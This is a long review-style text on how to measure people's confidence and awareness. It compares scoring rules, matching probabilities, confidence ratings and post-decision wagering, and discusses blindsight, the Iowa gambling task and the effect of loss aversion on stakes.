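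They therefore looked for rules that are strictly truthful, meaning that honesty is better than any other strategy. In one rule, a subject who gives a probability x of at least one half to her answer wins 3x²/2 − x³ if she is right and loses x³ if she is wrong. If her true confidence is p, her average gain is 3px²/2 − x³, which is highest at x = p. This rule works if the subject is risk-neutral, or if the experimenter knows her attitude to risk and can adjust the winnings to suit it. They also found a rule that is truthful whatever the subject's attitude to risk, but not strictly truthful. The subject wins or loses a fixed sum depending on which side of 50% her report falls, so Clara earns the same by reporting 70% or 99%.

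They then proved that no rule can be both strictly truthful and independent of risk attitude. Suppose a subject can report either "left" or "no idea". Compared with "no idea", the report "left" earns an extra G if the left circle is correct and loses L if it isn't. A risk-neutral subject at 50% will prefer "no idea" only if L is greater than G, and one at 70% will prefer "left" only if 0.7G is greater than 0.3L, so L must lie between G and 2.33G. For a subject who weighs losses two and a half times as heavily as gains, L must lie between 0.4G and 0.93G, so no value of L works for both kinds of subject.

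The impossibility theorem does not cover the matching probability, which is strictly truthful whatever the subject's attitude to risk. In the proof, only the report and the state of the signal determine what the subject receives, so each report leads to just two outcomes. She must compare a larger gain in one state with a larger loss in the other, and that comparison depends on her attitude to risk. The matching probability adds a random draw that is independent of the signal, and it pays either the prize or nothing. Clara compares two chances of the same gain, so the weight she gives to gains multiplies both sides and cancels out. The theorem is therefore an argument against rules that pay sums of money fixed by the report and the answer, but not against rules that pay in lotteries.

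Lotteries do not remove bias, however. If Clara expects the left circle because the last three correct answers were on the right, her matching probability will reflect that expectation. Ferraioli and colleagues suggest asking for the subject's expectation before the signal appears, but the experimenter can subtract it only if he knows how she combines it with what she perceives. Choosing the signals at random helps if her bias comes from seeing patterns in earlier trials.

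### Three rules in a dot experiment

Massoni and colleagues tested 113 students in Paris on a task like Clara's. Two circles appeared for 700 milliseconds, one with 50 dots, and the student said which had more dots. The task had 100 trials at five levels of difficulty. After every answer, 40 students gave a matching probability, 35 chose from the quadratic menu, and 38 rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The raters earned 10 cents for each correct answer, whatever rating they gave.

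The researchers could not observe true confidence, so they estimated from each student's accuracy how noisy her perception was. They calculated how confident an ideal observer with equally noisy perception would be. The matching probabilities came closest to the predicted spread of confidence. On one measure of the gap, where zero is a perfect fit, the matching probabilities averaged 0.52, the ratings 0.81 and the quadratic rule 0.86.

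Students using the quadratic menu chose the 50% option on 25.5% of trials and the 100% option on 39.8%. With matching probabilities, the figures were 3.8% and 22.6%. Caution can explain the 50% choices, but it should have made 100% choices rarer, and the model predicted only about 18% of them. The menu did not mention probabilities, so some students may have had trouble translating their confidence into payments.

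The many reports of 50% under the quadratic rule could be mistaken for evidence of unconscious knowledge. When students reported 50% under this rule, they were right 58.9% of the time, significantly more than chance. By the guessing criterion, they had knowledge they were unaware of. But a cautious person who is 60% sure may also report 50% to get the safe payment, which would produce the same result. At reports of 50%, accuracy was 56.7% with matching probabilities and 53.3% with ratings, neither reliably different from chance. The three figures also did not differ reliably from each other, so they are a reason for caution about the quadratic rule but don't prove that it created the effect.

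The choice of rule made less difference to average type 2 sensitivity, which Massoni and colleagues measured as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had received higher confidence than a wrong one. Students fell short of the ideal observer by about 0.07 on this scale with matching probabilities and by about 0.06 with each of the other rules. The rules differed more in how well they ranked individuals. The correlation between a student's predicted and actual sensitivity was 0.36 with matching probabilities, 0.29 with ratings and 0.06 with the quadratic rule. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. The ratings were also at a disadvantage because the scale started at 75% and many students left it there. The experiment therefore gives good reason to prefer matching probabilities to the quadratic rule, but less reason to prefer them to a well-designed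 rating scale.

### When people see the incentives

A rule can reward honesty in theory and still lead people away from it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this by asking for probabilities they had already given to the participants. A computer picked a red or a blue urn, participants learned that red had, for example, an eight in ten chance, and they had to report the chance of red. They could win $8 under the binarized quadratic rule. Everyone heard that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning, but groups of about 60 students received different amounts of further detail. Any report that differed from the known chance counted as false:

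| Information about the payments | False reports | False reports when the known chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the method without figures | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% |

People who saw the exact incentives gave almost twice as many false reports as people who saw none. Their errors also leaned towards 50%, which the binarized rule was supposed to prevent. Another group did not see the exact incentives at first but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

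The payments suggest that people misreport because moving a report toward 50% improves their chance of winning in the worse case and barely lowers their overall chance. Someone who knows that red has an 80% chance and says so has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. If she says 70%, those chances become 91% and 51%, and her overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%. Some participants explained that they stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance whichever urn came up. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict who misreported. The binarized rule removes the reason to hedge over amounts of money, but people can still hedge between their chances of winning under each urn. The calculator reduced false reports, so some participants had probably also failed to combine the chances correctly.

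Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study in which men were more confident than women of coming first out of four in an adding contest. Among participants who did not see the incentives, men rated their probability of winning about 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. Among those who saw the incentives, the gap was about 4 points and could have been due to chance. The gap was smaller because men's reports were further from the centre without this information, so they had more room to move towards it.

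Healy and Kagel got much better results on easy questions in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. When individuals had to report a known chance of 60%, 96.6% did so under the binarized rule, 91.7% with the list form of the matching probability, and 92.1% without details of the incentives. Participants also answered in pairs, and Healy and Kagel read their chat messages for signs that they were misreporting their beliefs. They found such signs in 8 of 61 pairs under the binarized rule and 3 of 61 with the list. They suspect that the screen in the Pittsburgh experiment contributed to its errors, because participants there clicked on a slider beside chances of winning that changed as they moved it, while participants in Healy and Kagel's experiment typed a number.

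They also tried the linear rule, under which anyone who is 60% sure does best by reporting 100%. About 90% of individuals still reported 60%. One pair noticed that the higher number raised their chance of winning and chose 100, but most people don't seem to exploit a rule just because they can. This makes it more plausible that people who divide tokens are expressing their confidence. However, these participants had been asked for a probability and may have thought it wrong to give a false one, whereas putting ten tokens on one box isn't a false statement.

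The matching probability can also confuse people. Sun gave 99 people online a known chance and asked them to report it, with or without a full explanation of the rule. The explanation increased false reports, but only among participants who then failed at least one of four questions about how the rule worked. Compared with people who received no explanation, those participants reported falsely about 23 percentage points more often, while those who passed all four questions did about as well. One participant complained of "totally convoluted directions". *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that both the binarized rule and the matching probability took people more time and effort than an unpaid question, without making their reports clearly more accurate. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors. People who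 were good at reasoning about probability did better with the matching probability, but not with the binarized rule.

### Matching the rule to the subject

These findings favour simple rules, and sometimes simple questions. Danz and colleagues suggest that researchers who need to know only whether a belief exceeds some level should ask just that, because they can then make a wrong response more costly. For example, if Clara is 70% sure, reporting 50% lowers her chance of winning by 2 percentage points under the matching probability and by 4 under the binarized quadratic rule, while taking the coin in a no-loss gamble lowers it by 20. The no-loss gamble is the best of the five rules for an adult in a study of unconscious knowledge, where the main question is whether she is guessing.

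Measuring calibration requires a number, and for adults who can follow the instructions, the matching probability has the strongest case. Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, recommends explaining the list in the opening instructions or an optional window, leaving it off the decision screen, and having people type their answer. The experimenter should also check that they understand the procedure. For people who may not, a rising number is easier to follow than an abstract lottery. The subject watches the lottery's chance of winning increase and stops it when she would rather have the lottery than bet on her own answer. Li Hao and Daniel Houser found in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* (2012) that this version measured beliefs more accurately than asking for a number when enough of the participants were naive. However, the computer's randomly drawn number may come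 up before she stops, and then the experimenter learns only that her confidence was higher than that number.

An unpaid rating may do as well as either paid rule in a short online study, or in one that compares a person's right answers with her own wrong ones. The quadratic rule is more useful for scoring probabilities than for getting cautious people to reveal them. Meteorologists use it to judge forecasts, and developers can use it during training to score a language model's stated confidence.

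Young children and animals can't use rules that require understanding percentages. An experimenter can give them tokens or a choice between two rewards, but has to learn from their behaviour how they respond to known chances. A choice between a high and a low stake at even odds is easy to explain to almost anyone, but it gives the least information about confidence and depends most on how the subject feels about losing.

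## Reading a low stake as lack of awareness

In 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey of the University of Oxford proposed post-decision wagering as an objective measure of awareness. They reasoned that people who want money will stake high on an answer if they know it is right, so people who often answer correctly but fail to stake high must not know that they are right. They tried the method on a patient with blindsight, on people learning an artificial grammar and on players of a card game.

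### Right answers and low stakes

The patient, known as GY, had damaged his visual cortex in an accident and reported seeing nothing in the right half of his visual field. On each trial, he said whether a small, faint striped pattern had appeared there and then staked either 50 pence or £1 on his answer at even odds. According to Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness*, he was right on 70% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%, but he staked £1 on only 48% of his right answers. He chose his stakes "almost at random", in the words of Scientific American's *Put Your Money Where Your Mind Is*, though he staked high when he was aware of a pattern.

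He won less than he would have by staking £1 every time. Over 100 trials, that would have earned him £70 from his right answers and lost him £30 on his wrong ones, a gain of £40. If he staked high on 48% of his right answers and 48% of his wrong ones, he gained a little under £30. Had he known which answers were right and staked high only on those, he would have gained £55.

In the second experiment, healthy volunteers did an artificial grammar task like Reber's and staked a small amount or twice as much on each judgement. They were right 81% of the time and staked high on 45% of their right answers and 32% of their wrong ones. These figures imply that they were right on about 78% of low-stake judgements and about 86% of high-stake ones. If a low stake meant a guess, they had a great deal of unconscious knowledge by the guessing criterion. But they staked high more often when they were right,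 so they had some idea of which answers to trust.

In both experiments, people knew more than their stakes suggested. It is less clear what they would have staked had they been fully aware of what they knew. GY was wrong on three trials in ten, so even with perfect insight into a faint signal, he might have known only that a particular answer was 70% likely to be right. A cautious person like Clara may stake low at that level of confidence.

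### Why stakes rather than ratings

Persaud, McLeod and Cowey preferred stakes to confidence ratings mainly because money gives people a motive to reveal what they know. They warn that people giving ratings have no such motive, so they "may underrate their confidence or withhold conscious knowledge" (quoted in Bownds, 2007, *Objective measurement of awareness*).

They also thought that a rating measures the wrong thing. Persaud said in Scientific American's *Consciousness May Be a Sure Bet* that to rate a decision, people must look inward and judge whether it was more like a guess or more like the decisions they are aware of making. He called this "a rather difficult thing" and said it shows whether people are "aware of their awareness". In his view, a bet measures awareness directly because people only have to try to win.

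Persaud accepts that people who don't care about the money have little reason to reveal what they know, and recommends comparing each person's bets across conditions. GY's high stakes on patterns he was aware of allow this comparison, and show that he understood the bets and was willing to risk £1. But a cautious man who is almost certain of what he sees and 70% sure of what he doesn't see would also stake high on the first and low on the second. The comparison is therefore convincing only if the patterns GY was aware of were hard enough that he got them wrong about as often as the others.

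### One signal and two thresholds

Colin Clifford, Ehsan Arabzadeh and Justin Harris asked in 2008 whether GY could have produced the same results by basing his stakes on the same visual evidence as his answers. They used signal detection theory, which treats a decision as a response to a signal that varies in strength from trial to trial. Random activity sometimes makes the signal strong even when nothing is there. In such a model, GY answers "yes" if the signal passes one threshold and stakes high if it passes another. As Persaud recounts, they showed that this model could reproduce GY's behaviour.

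The following figures are an illustration chosen to fit GY's results. The pattern appears on 100 of 200 trials:

| Signal | Trials with the pattern | Trials without it | Answer | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | 30 | 70 | No | Low |
| Between the thresholds | 3 | 3 | Yes | Low |
| Above both thresholds | 67 | 27 | Yes | High |

GY is right on 140 of 200 trials (70%). He stakes high on 67 of his right answers (48%) and on 27 of his 60 wrong ones (45%). His stakes depend entirely on the signal behind his answers, but by the zero-correlation criterion he seems almost wholly unaware of what he knows. His stakes fail to separate right answers from wrong ones because he always stakes low when he answers "no", meaning that nothing was there, and his "no" answers are right just as often as his "yes" answers. People may well be reluctant to bet that they have missed nothing.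 An experimenter could detect this habit by analysing the "yes" and "no" answers separately.

Under the model, GY could have been aware of the patterns and still bet as he did, but this doesn't establish that he was aware of them. Jimenez and colleagues recount that Charles Eriksen objected in 1960 that spoken reports may reflect only a person's standard for reporting. A bet depends instead on a person's standard for risking money, and the experimenter can't observe either standard.

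Persaud replies that the method never assumed that people use different information for their answers and their stakes. If GY used the same information for both, Persaud finds it hard to explain why he used it well when answering but badly when betting, unless he was unaware. However, GY may have set a high threshold for staking £1 because he disliked losing, a possibility that *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* (Fleming and Dolan, 2010) investigated. Or he may have had faint impressions without realising how reliable they were, in which case he lacked knowledge about himself, but not necessarily about the pattern. GY's insistence that he was guessing favours Persaud's explanation, but betting was supposed to remove the need to rely on what people say about their own awareness.

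Clifford and colleagues' other objection, that always staking high earns the most, also applies to GY, who could have earned his extra £10 without any idea which of his answers were right. However, *Measuring consciousness* (Sandberg, Timmermans and colleagues, 2010) cites a report by Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher that only 2 of more than 100 people adopted the policy of always staking high, even when experimenters encouraged them to stake high. This undermines the inference from GY's bets, which assumed that people bet in the way that earns them the most. If most people with ordinary vision also pass up money by staking low, GY's failure to maximise his earnings is not good evidence that he was unaware of anything.

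### Judging an answer and seeing a pattern

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objected in 2008 that a wager measures how people judge their own performance, rather than what they experience. To choose his stake, GY had to judge whether his answer was right, which is different from reporting what he saw.

Confidence in an answer and awareness of the stimulus can differ in either direction. Someone with no medical training may see an X-ray clearly and have no idea whether the bone is broken. She would stake little on her answer, but it would be absurd to conclude that she hadn't seen the X-ray. Conversely, a patient with blindsight who has learned from experience that his guesses are usually right could stake a lot on them while seeing nothing. *Measuring consciousness* (Seth, Dienes and colleagues, 2008) describes this possibility as consciously knowing without consciously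 seeing.

They also dispute that a bet is more direct or objective than a rating. Both require people to judge their own answers, and both depend on a threshold that caution can shift. Even under the zero-correlation criterion, caution that varies from trial to trial will obscure a real connection between stakes and accuracy. Seth and colleagues add that people might unconsciously learn to stake more on their right answers while still believing they were guessing, and their bets would then look like evidence of awareness. They also mention unpublished work of their own in which people did the opposite, reporting awareness but staking indiscriminately.

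How much this matters depends on what makes a mental state conscious, which the bets can't establish. According to higher-order thought theories, a state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it. On this view, a bet's dependence on a judgement about oneself is not a defect, since all conscious states involve some awareness of that kind. If sensory experience does not require such awareness, GY might have had a dim experience of the pattern without forming any view about whether he had answered correctly. Some psychologists treat the ability to tell things apart as sufficient for awareness, in which case GY was aware of the patterns because he detected 70% of them correctly.

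Seth went further and argued that "no behavioral measure, subjective or objective, is up to the job" of measuring consciousness directly. This objection applies equally to ratings and bets, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

Persaud, McLeod and Cowey replied in *Commentary to Note by Seth* (2008) that experiments, such as those with GY, show what post-decision wagering measures. They had pointed out that choosing between a high and a low stake is much like choosing between "yes" and "no", yet GY did well at the yes-or-no decision and badly at betting. They took this to suggest that betting is a special kind of decision that requires awareness of one's performance. If GY's performance really did differ between the two decisions, successful betting must require something that detection does not. But Seth said that a bet measures awareness of one's performance, so the argument does not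 show that GY had no visual experience.

The objection is weaker for the artificial grammar experiment, where nobody doubts that people saw the letters. The experimenter wants to find out whether people know that a string is grammatical, and a bet on that judgement is a reasonable test. But the bet can't show whether they know the rules. Seth and colleagues compare this to a native speaker who is certain that a sentence is ungrammatical but has no idea why. She would place a high stake on her judgement, although her knowledge of the rule is unconscious.

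### The dispute over the card game

Persaud, McLeod and Cowey's third experiment concerned a question that psychologists had been arguing about for a decade. In the Iowa gambling task, players repeatedly take a card from one of four decks. Every card wins some money, and some cards also lose money. The players don't know in advance that two of the decks make a loss in the long run. Zapata, Comay and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Sensitivity on the Iowa Gambling Task Reveals Awareness*, list the standard payoffs:

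| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $25 to $75 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues reported in 1997 that healthy players begin to favour the good decks, C and D, before they know these decks are better. The experimenters stopped the game after 20 cards, and again after every ten, to ask players what they knew and felt about the game. They also found that players' skin conductance rose more before a bad choice than before a good one. Damasio explained such results with "somatic markers", bodily reactions that reflect how earlier choices turned out and can guide a person without her awareness.

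Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the original questions were too vague, because people may not mention knowledge they still consider tentative. They had 20 students answer the original questions and another 20 answer much more precise ones. The second group rated each deck, estimated its average result and the frequency and size of its losses, and named the deck they would choose if they could use only one for the rest of the game. Each time the experimenters asked, starting after the twentieth card, most of these students identified one of the better decks. Nearly all the students who chose well at a given point could also say which decks were better, and more students knew this than acted on it.

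Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks that had done best for that player so far. The order of the cards is fixed, and decks A and B are ahead early in the game, so a player who prefers them at that stage is responding sensibly to the cards she has seen. They add that even the original paper had no statistically significant evidence that players made good choices before they had any conscious preference.

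Bechara and colleagues replied in 2005 that detailed questions might help players acquire the knowledge the questions are meant to detect. Maia and McClelland had found no reliable difference between the two groups in how often they chose from the good decks, so the detailed questions did not noticeably improve play. But the questions could have made players aware of something that was already guiding their choices.

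Persaud, McLeod and Cowey used stakes to test players' awareness. Players chose a card and staked a low or a high amount on it before turning it over. They usually took at least 30 cards from the good decks before they began to stake high on them. When the experimenters used Maia and McClelland's questionnaire, this delay disappeared. Zapata and colleagues report that with the original, broader questions, players still made good choices before they showed awareness. Persaud concludes that the earlier studies had different results because their questions affected players' awareness differently.

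That is good evidence that detailed questions change how people bet, but they don't necessarily do so by making unconscious knowledge conscious. A player can choose a deck because she thinks it is better than the others, but she has a reason to stake high only if she also thinks it makes a profit. If she believes that deck A loses $25 a card and deck C roughly breaks even, she will choose C but have no reason to raise her stake on it. If an experimenter then asks her to estimate the average result of each deck, she may work out that C is profitable and begin to stake high, even though she was aware all along that she preferred C. The 30-card delay may therefore partly be the time players take to get from comparing the decks to believing that one is profitable.

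Konstantinidis and Shanks (2014), in *Don't bet on it!*, challenged the use of wagers to measure awareness in decisions of this kind. Citing them, Zapata and colleagues note that the best betting strategy is hard to identify and that players may bet low because they dislike losing.

In 2025 Zapata and colleagues replaced the stakes with confidence ratings. After each choice, before seeing the result, players rated from 1 to 4 how confident they were that they had chosen well. For each block of 20 cards, the researchers calculated each player's type 2 sensitivity, which here means the ability to give higher ratings to choices from the good decks. They tested 44 people online and then 47 in a laboratory, and preregistered the second experiment. In nearly every block, players whose ratings distinguished better between good and bad choices also chose from the good decks more often. Very few players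 chose well without this ability, while many more had it and chose badly. The researchers concluded that awareness is necessary for good play but not sufficient.

Their results are hard to reconcile with long periods of good play guided by unconscious knowledge, but they are not a strong test of a short delay between good play and awareness. The players as a group did not choose the good decks significantly more than half the time in any block of either experiment, so there was little good play for unconscious knowledge to explain. A correlation within 20 cards also can't show whether awareness or good choices came first. The objection to questionnaires still partly applies to the ratings, since a player who must rate every choice may think harder about the decks than one who simply plays.

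The scoring is also a problem, because Zapata and colleagues counted decks C and D as right from the first card. In the first block of the laboratory experiment, type 2 sensitivity was below chance, so players were more confident when they chose the bad decks. But those decks do better at first, as Maia and McClelland had noted, so the players may have judged the cards they had seen quite accurately. On balance, the evidence favours conscious knowledge as the main guide to play in this game, and the delay in staking high is too ambiguous to outweigh that evidence.

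### Whether betting draws out more knowledge

If money encourages people to reveal what they know, they should withhold less when they bet than when they give a rating. Sandberg and colleagues tested this with 36 people, 12 for each of three scales. A circle, square, diamond or triangle appeared on a screen for between 16 and 192 milliseconds, and then a mask made up of all four shapes covered it. Participants identified the shape, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly, and then used a four-point scale. One group rated how clearly they had seen the shape, another rated their confidence in the answer, and the third staked €5, €10, €15 or €20 on it.

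The groups identified the shapes about equally well overall. They differed in how often they were right when they chose the lowest point on their scale:

| Scale | Lowest point | Right answers at the lowest point | Shortest display with accuracy above chance at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | No experience | 27.9% | 80 ms |
| Confidence | Not confident at all | 36.6% | 64 ms |
| Stake | €5 | 42.0% | 48 ms |

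By the guessing criterion, the bettors had the most unconscious knowledge. But the participants were assigned to the groups at random and did the same task, so there is no reason to think the bettors were less aware of what they knew. More likely, they chose the lowest stake on many trials when they had some idea of the answer. Betting therefore seems to have made people less willing to express what they knew, which is the opposite of what Persaud, McLeod and Cowey had claimed. The bettors also mostly chose €5 or €20 and made little use of the two middle stakes, while people rating visibility often chose the middle of their scale.

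Having four shapes to choose from probably made this worse. If the bets were at even odds, as GY's were, a person who was 40% confident had good reason to stake no more than €5, even though she knew more than someone guessing, who would be right 25% of the time. One might expect 42% accuracy at the lowest stake if many of the bettors were fully aware that they had a weak idea and bet accordingly. This explanation does not apply to GY or to the grammar experiment, because with only two possible answers, any knowledge at all takes a person above 50%.

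The visibility scale had a different kind of advantage, because it also records experience that may not help identify the shape. Someone who saw a flash but couldn't make out its shape could report a vague experience, and her trial would not count among those at the lowest point. Comparing stakes with confidence ratings is therefore more instructive, since both concern whether the answer is right. Accuracy at the lowest point was still reliably higher for stakes than for confidence ratings. Otherwise, the two performed similarly. Each step up the scale multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 3.9 for stakes and 3.8 for confidence, compared with 6.3 for visibility.

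The bettors played for imaginary money, which limits what the experiment can show about incentives. Real cash might have made them more willing to use weak knowledge, or more afraid of losing. Sandberg and colleagues cite Persaud, McLeod and Cowey as a precedent for imaginary money, although that 2007 paper describes its method as offering people cash rewards. Sandberg and colleagues also note evidence from Persaud and McLeod that the prospect of real profit can improve people's accuracy. If so, paying people for bets to measure their awareness may also change how well they do the task.

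In an artificial grammar experiment, Dienes and Seth also found that people were less ready to indicate high confidence by betting than by saying so. Stakes were no more sensitive to conscious knowledge than spoken confidence was. For adults who can describe their confidence, a simple choice between a high and a low stake therefore seems to have no advantage that offsets the extra caution it produces.

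### Confidence and appearance

Confidence ratings avoid some of the problems of betting, but they can also change when a person's experience does not. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, analysed two experiments with a total of 204 people. Participants saw a line for half a second. They then either judged whether it was shorter or longer than a reference line and reported high or low confidence, or adjusted another line until it looked as long as the one they had seen. They didn't know which task was coming, so they could not look at the line differently for each task.

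The researchers tried to bias the judgements in three ways. Some participants saw lines with arrowheads at the ends, which make a line look longer or shorter than it is (the Müller-Lyer illusion). Others knew that lines of one kind, long or short, were three times as common as the other. A third group lost five points for wrongly answering "long" and one point for wrongly answering "short" in one half of the experiment, and the reverse in the other half. All three methods changed people's answers, but only the illusion changed the lengths they reproduced. The penalties and frequencies therefore seem to have affected what people decided but not how the lines looked to them.

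Confidence nevertheless shifted in all three groups. The line length at which people were least confident was slightly shorter than the reference line when conditions encouraged the answer "long", and slightly longer when they encouraged "short". The same happened in the second experiment, where people reported their confidence only after giving their answer, although the evidence for an effect of the penalties was weaker.

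A shift caused by the frequencies is reasonable, because if most lines are long, "long" is more likely to be the right answer, and confidence should reflect this even if it doesn't change what a person sees. The penalties are more troubling for anyone who uses confidence to measure experience or accuracy, because the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't affect which answer is right. The researchers found one possible way to tell the cases apart. The illusion affected people's confidence more than their answers, while the penalties and the frequencies did the opposite.

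These participants did not bet on their answers, and their penalties depended only on whether they judged the line correctly. A person choosing a stake has to think about gains and losses while expressing her confidence, so there is at least as much reason to expect money to affect her response without affecting what she sees. To use stakes to study experience, an experimenter would need a separate check on how things looked to people, such as having them reproduce what they saw.

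## How fear of loss lowers the stake

Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher argued in 2008 that people may stake little on an answer they know because they dislike losing money. Persaud explains that this dislike would account for low stakes on pure guesses, which expected gain can't explain.

Fear of loss is a problem for anyone who treats a low stake as a sign that the subject is unaware. People who dislike losing will stake low not only on guesses but also on answers they are moderately sure of. The method relies on this dislike of losing, even though it distorts the stakes. Schurger and Sher proposed that, instead of placing a stake, people should choose on each trial whether their winnings depend on their own answer or on a chance event, such as a coin flip.

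### Confident enough to win, too cautious to bet

Suppose Clara can stake 50 pence or £1 at even odds. If she gives losses λ times the weight of gains, she will stake £1 only when her confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). In the experiment described below, Fleming and Dolan estimated an average λ of 2.74, which gives a threshold of about 73%. With that λ, Clara would stake 50 pence whether she had no idea or was 70% sure.

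Suppose she now judges 100 pairs of circles. She is 65% sure of 60 answers and 85% sure of the other 40, and her accuracy matches her confidence. She stakes low on the first 60 and high on the other 40. She gets 39 of the first 60 right, and someone tossing a coin would get at least that many only about once in 70 attempts. She therefore has unconscious knowledge by the guessing criterion, although she could have told the experimenter how likely each answer was to be right. She stakes high on 34 of her 73 right answers, or 47%, close to the 48% for the blindsight patient GY.

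Her type 2 sensitivity would partly reveal her awareness, because she stakes high on only 6 of her 27 wrong answers (22%). But if the circles were harder and her confidence never rose above 73%, she would stake low every time. Her stakes would then be unrelated to her accuracy, and she would seem unaware by both criteria.

Schurger later tried to talk people out of this caution. In *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence*, Schurger, Kim and Cohen (2015) had students identify faint pictures of faces and houses and stake 5 or 20 cents on each answer. They told the students that they could bet high all the time but not low all the time, and to "go for it" on even a vague hunch. They still listed too few high stakes as a reason to exclude a participant's data. Such instructions may lower the confidence people need before they bet high, but they also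 make the stakes depend on how seriously each person takes the advice.

### Why the size of the high stake should matter

Fleming and Dolan tested the effect of money by changing the high stake while keeping the task the same. People saw a string of letters very briefly and said whether it was a word. To predict the effect, Fleming and Dolan first built a signal detection model in which each string produces some amount of evidence. The evidence tends to be greater for words than for non-words, although the two ranges overlap. A person answers "word" if the evidence falls above a midpoint and "non-word" if it falls below. The further the evidence is from the midpoint, the more likely the answer is to be right. The person therefore stakes low when the evidence falls in a band around the midpoint and high when it falls outside.

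The width of the band depends on what the high stake adds to a possible loss, divided by what it adds to a possible gain. If losses count 2.74 times as much as gains, this ratio is always 2.74. Raising the high stake from £1 to £10 multiplies both amounts equally, so it shouldn't change anyone's bets. The same holds if each extra pound matters less as amounts grow, as long as this happens equally for gains and losses.

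Fleming and Dolan assumed that it flattens faster for gains. In their model a gain of V is worth V raised to the power r, and a loss of V hurts by s times V raised to the power t, where s is the loss weight and r is smaller than t. The tenth pound won then adds little to the pleasure of winning, while the tenth pound lost still adds a good deal to the pain of losing. The following figures assume a low stake of 50 pence and a loss weight of 2.74. The exponents are chosen only for illustration:

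| High stake | Confidence needed if both exponents are 0.7 | Confidence needed if r is 0.7 and t is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | 73.3% | 76.8% |
| £2 | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| £5 | 73.3% | 80.5% |
| £10 | 73.3% | 82.2% |

So the simple threshold of 73% is an approximation. Greater caution at £10 than at £1 is also evidence of something more specific than a general dislike of losing, because a dislike that multiplied all losses by the same number would make people equally cautious at both stakes.

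### The same words for more money

Thirteen people took part on two consecutive days. The experimenters made the non-words by changing a vowel in a real four-letter word, and covered each string with a mask after a short display. They first found the display duration at which each person was right 79% of the time, then showed strings for 100%, 80% or 50% of that duration. The low stake was always 50 pence, while the high stake was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block of trials. One randomly chosen trial from each block counted for payment, so the experimenters could afford large stakes and people still had a reason to take every bet seriously.

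People identified the words equally well whatever the size of the high stake, but the larger it was, the less often they chose it after a right answer. This happened at all three display times. The model fitted the bets far better with a separate weight for losses than without one, even after a penalty for the added complexity. The weight ranged from 1.94 to 4.53 across individuals, which gives thresholds from 66% to 82% by the simple rule.

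That range is wide enough to change the interpretation of GY's bets. He was right on 70% of trials. If he had known only that each answer had a 70% chance of being right, he would have staked £1 every time with the lowest weight among these 13 people and 50 pence every time with the average weight. Fleming and Dolan also note that an experimenter could raise or lower a figure like GY's 48% by changing the size of the bet.

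A defender of betting could answer that the experimenter should measure type 2 sensitivity instead of counting high stakes. Caution would then affect the measurement little, since someone who bets high less often can still do so mainly when she is right. The model supports this defence, because it predicted that larger stakes would raise the betting criterion but barely change sensitivity, or even raise it slightly.

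For the two longer display times, the bets roughly agreed with the prediction, but for the faintest strings, sensitivity fell from 0.91 when the high stake was £1 to 0.50 when it was £10. A sensitivity of zero means that a person stakes high equally often on right and wrong answers. Someone with a sensitivity of 0.91 might stake high on 68% of her right answers and 32% of her wrong ones; at 0.50, the figures might be 60% and 40%. An experimenter who used £10 stakes would have concluded that people were less aware of which answers were right than one who used £1 stakes, even though the strings and display times were the same.

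Fleming and Dolan do not know why this happened. A possible large win or loss may distract people from judging their own performance, but that might also be expected to make them identify fewer words, and it didn't. The study had only 13 participants, and the fall in sensitivity needs replicating more than the fall in high stakes does. The fall in sensitivity is still troubling for studies of awareness, which typically use stimuli that people can barely detect.

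The experiment also bears on the suspicion that GY was reluctant to bet that he had missed nothing. People were much more cautious about staking high after answering "non-word" than after answering "word". This difference stayed about the same at every stake, so money doesn't seem to have caused it.

### Sweets, ratings and cards

Dienes and Seth compared stakes with stated confidence in an artificial grammar experiment. Seventy students memorised 15 strings of letters and then judged whether each of 60 new strings followed the same rules. The strings that were grammatical for half the students were ungrammatical for the other half, so a student who had learned nothing would score 50%. After each judgement, 40 students staked one or two sweets at even odds, while 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree. Those who bet learned what they had won only at the end, and those who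 finished in debt did not have to hand over any sweets.

The two groups learned about equally well, scoring 65% and 67%. Staking sweets separated right from wrong judgements no better than saying "guess" or "sure". Students who bet were 10.5 percentage points more accurate at the high stake than at the low one, while students who gave ratings were 15.2 points more accurate when they said "sure" than when they said "guess". This difference could be due to chance, but the data rule out an advantage for betting of more than about 2 points.

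The students also seem to have cared enough about the sweets to make an effort. In the grammar experiment by Persaud, McLeod and Cowey, people staked one or two pounds, and their accuracy differed by about 8 points between the two stakes.

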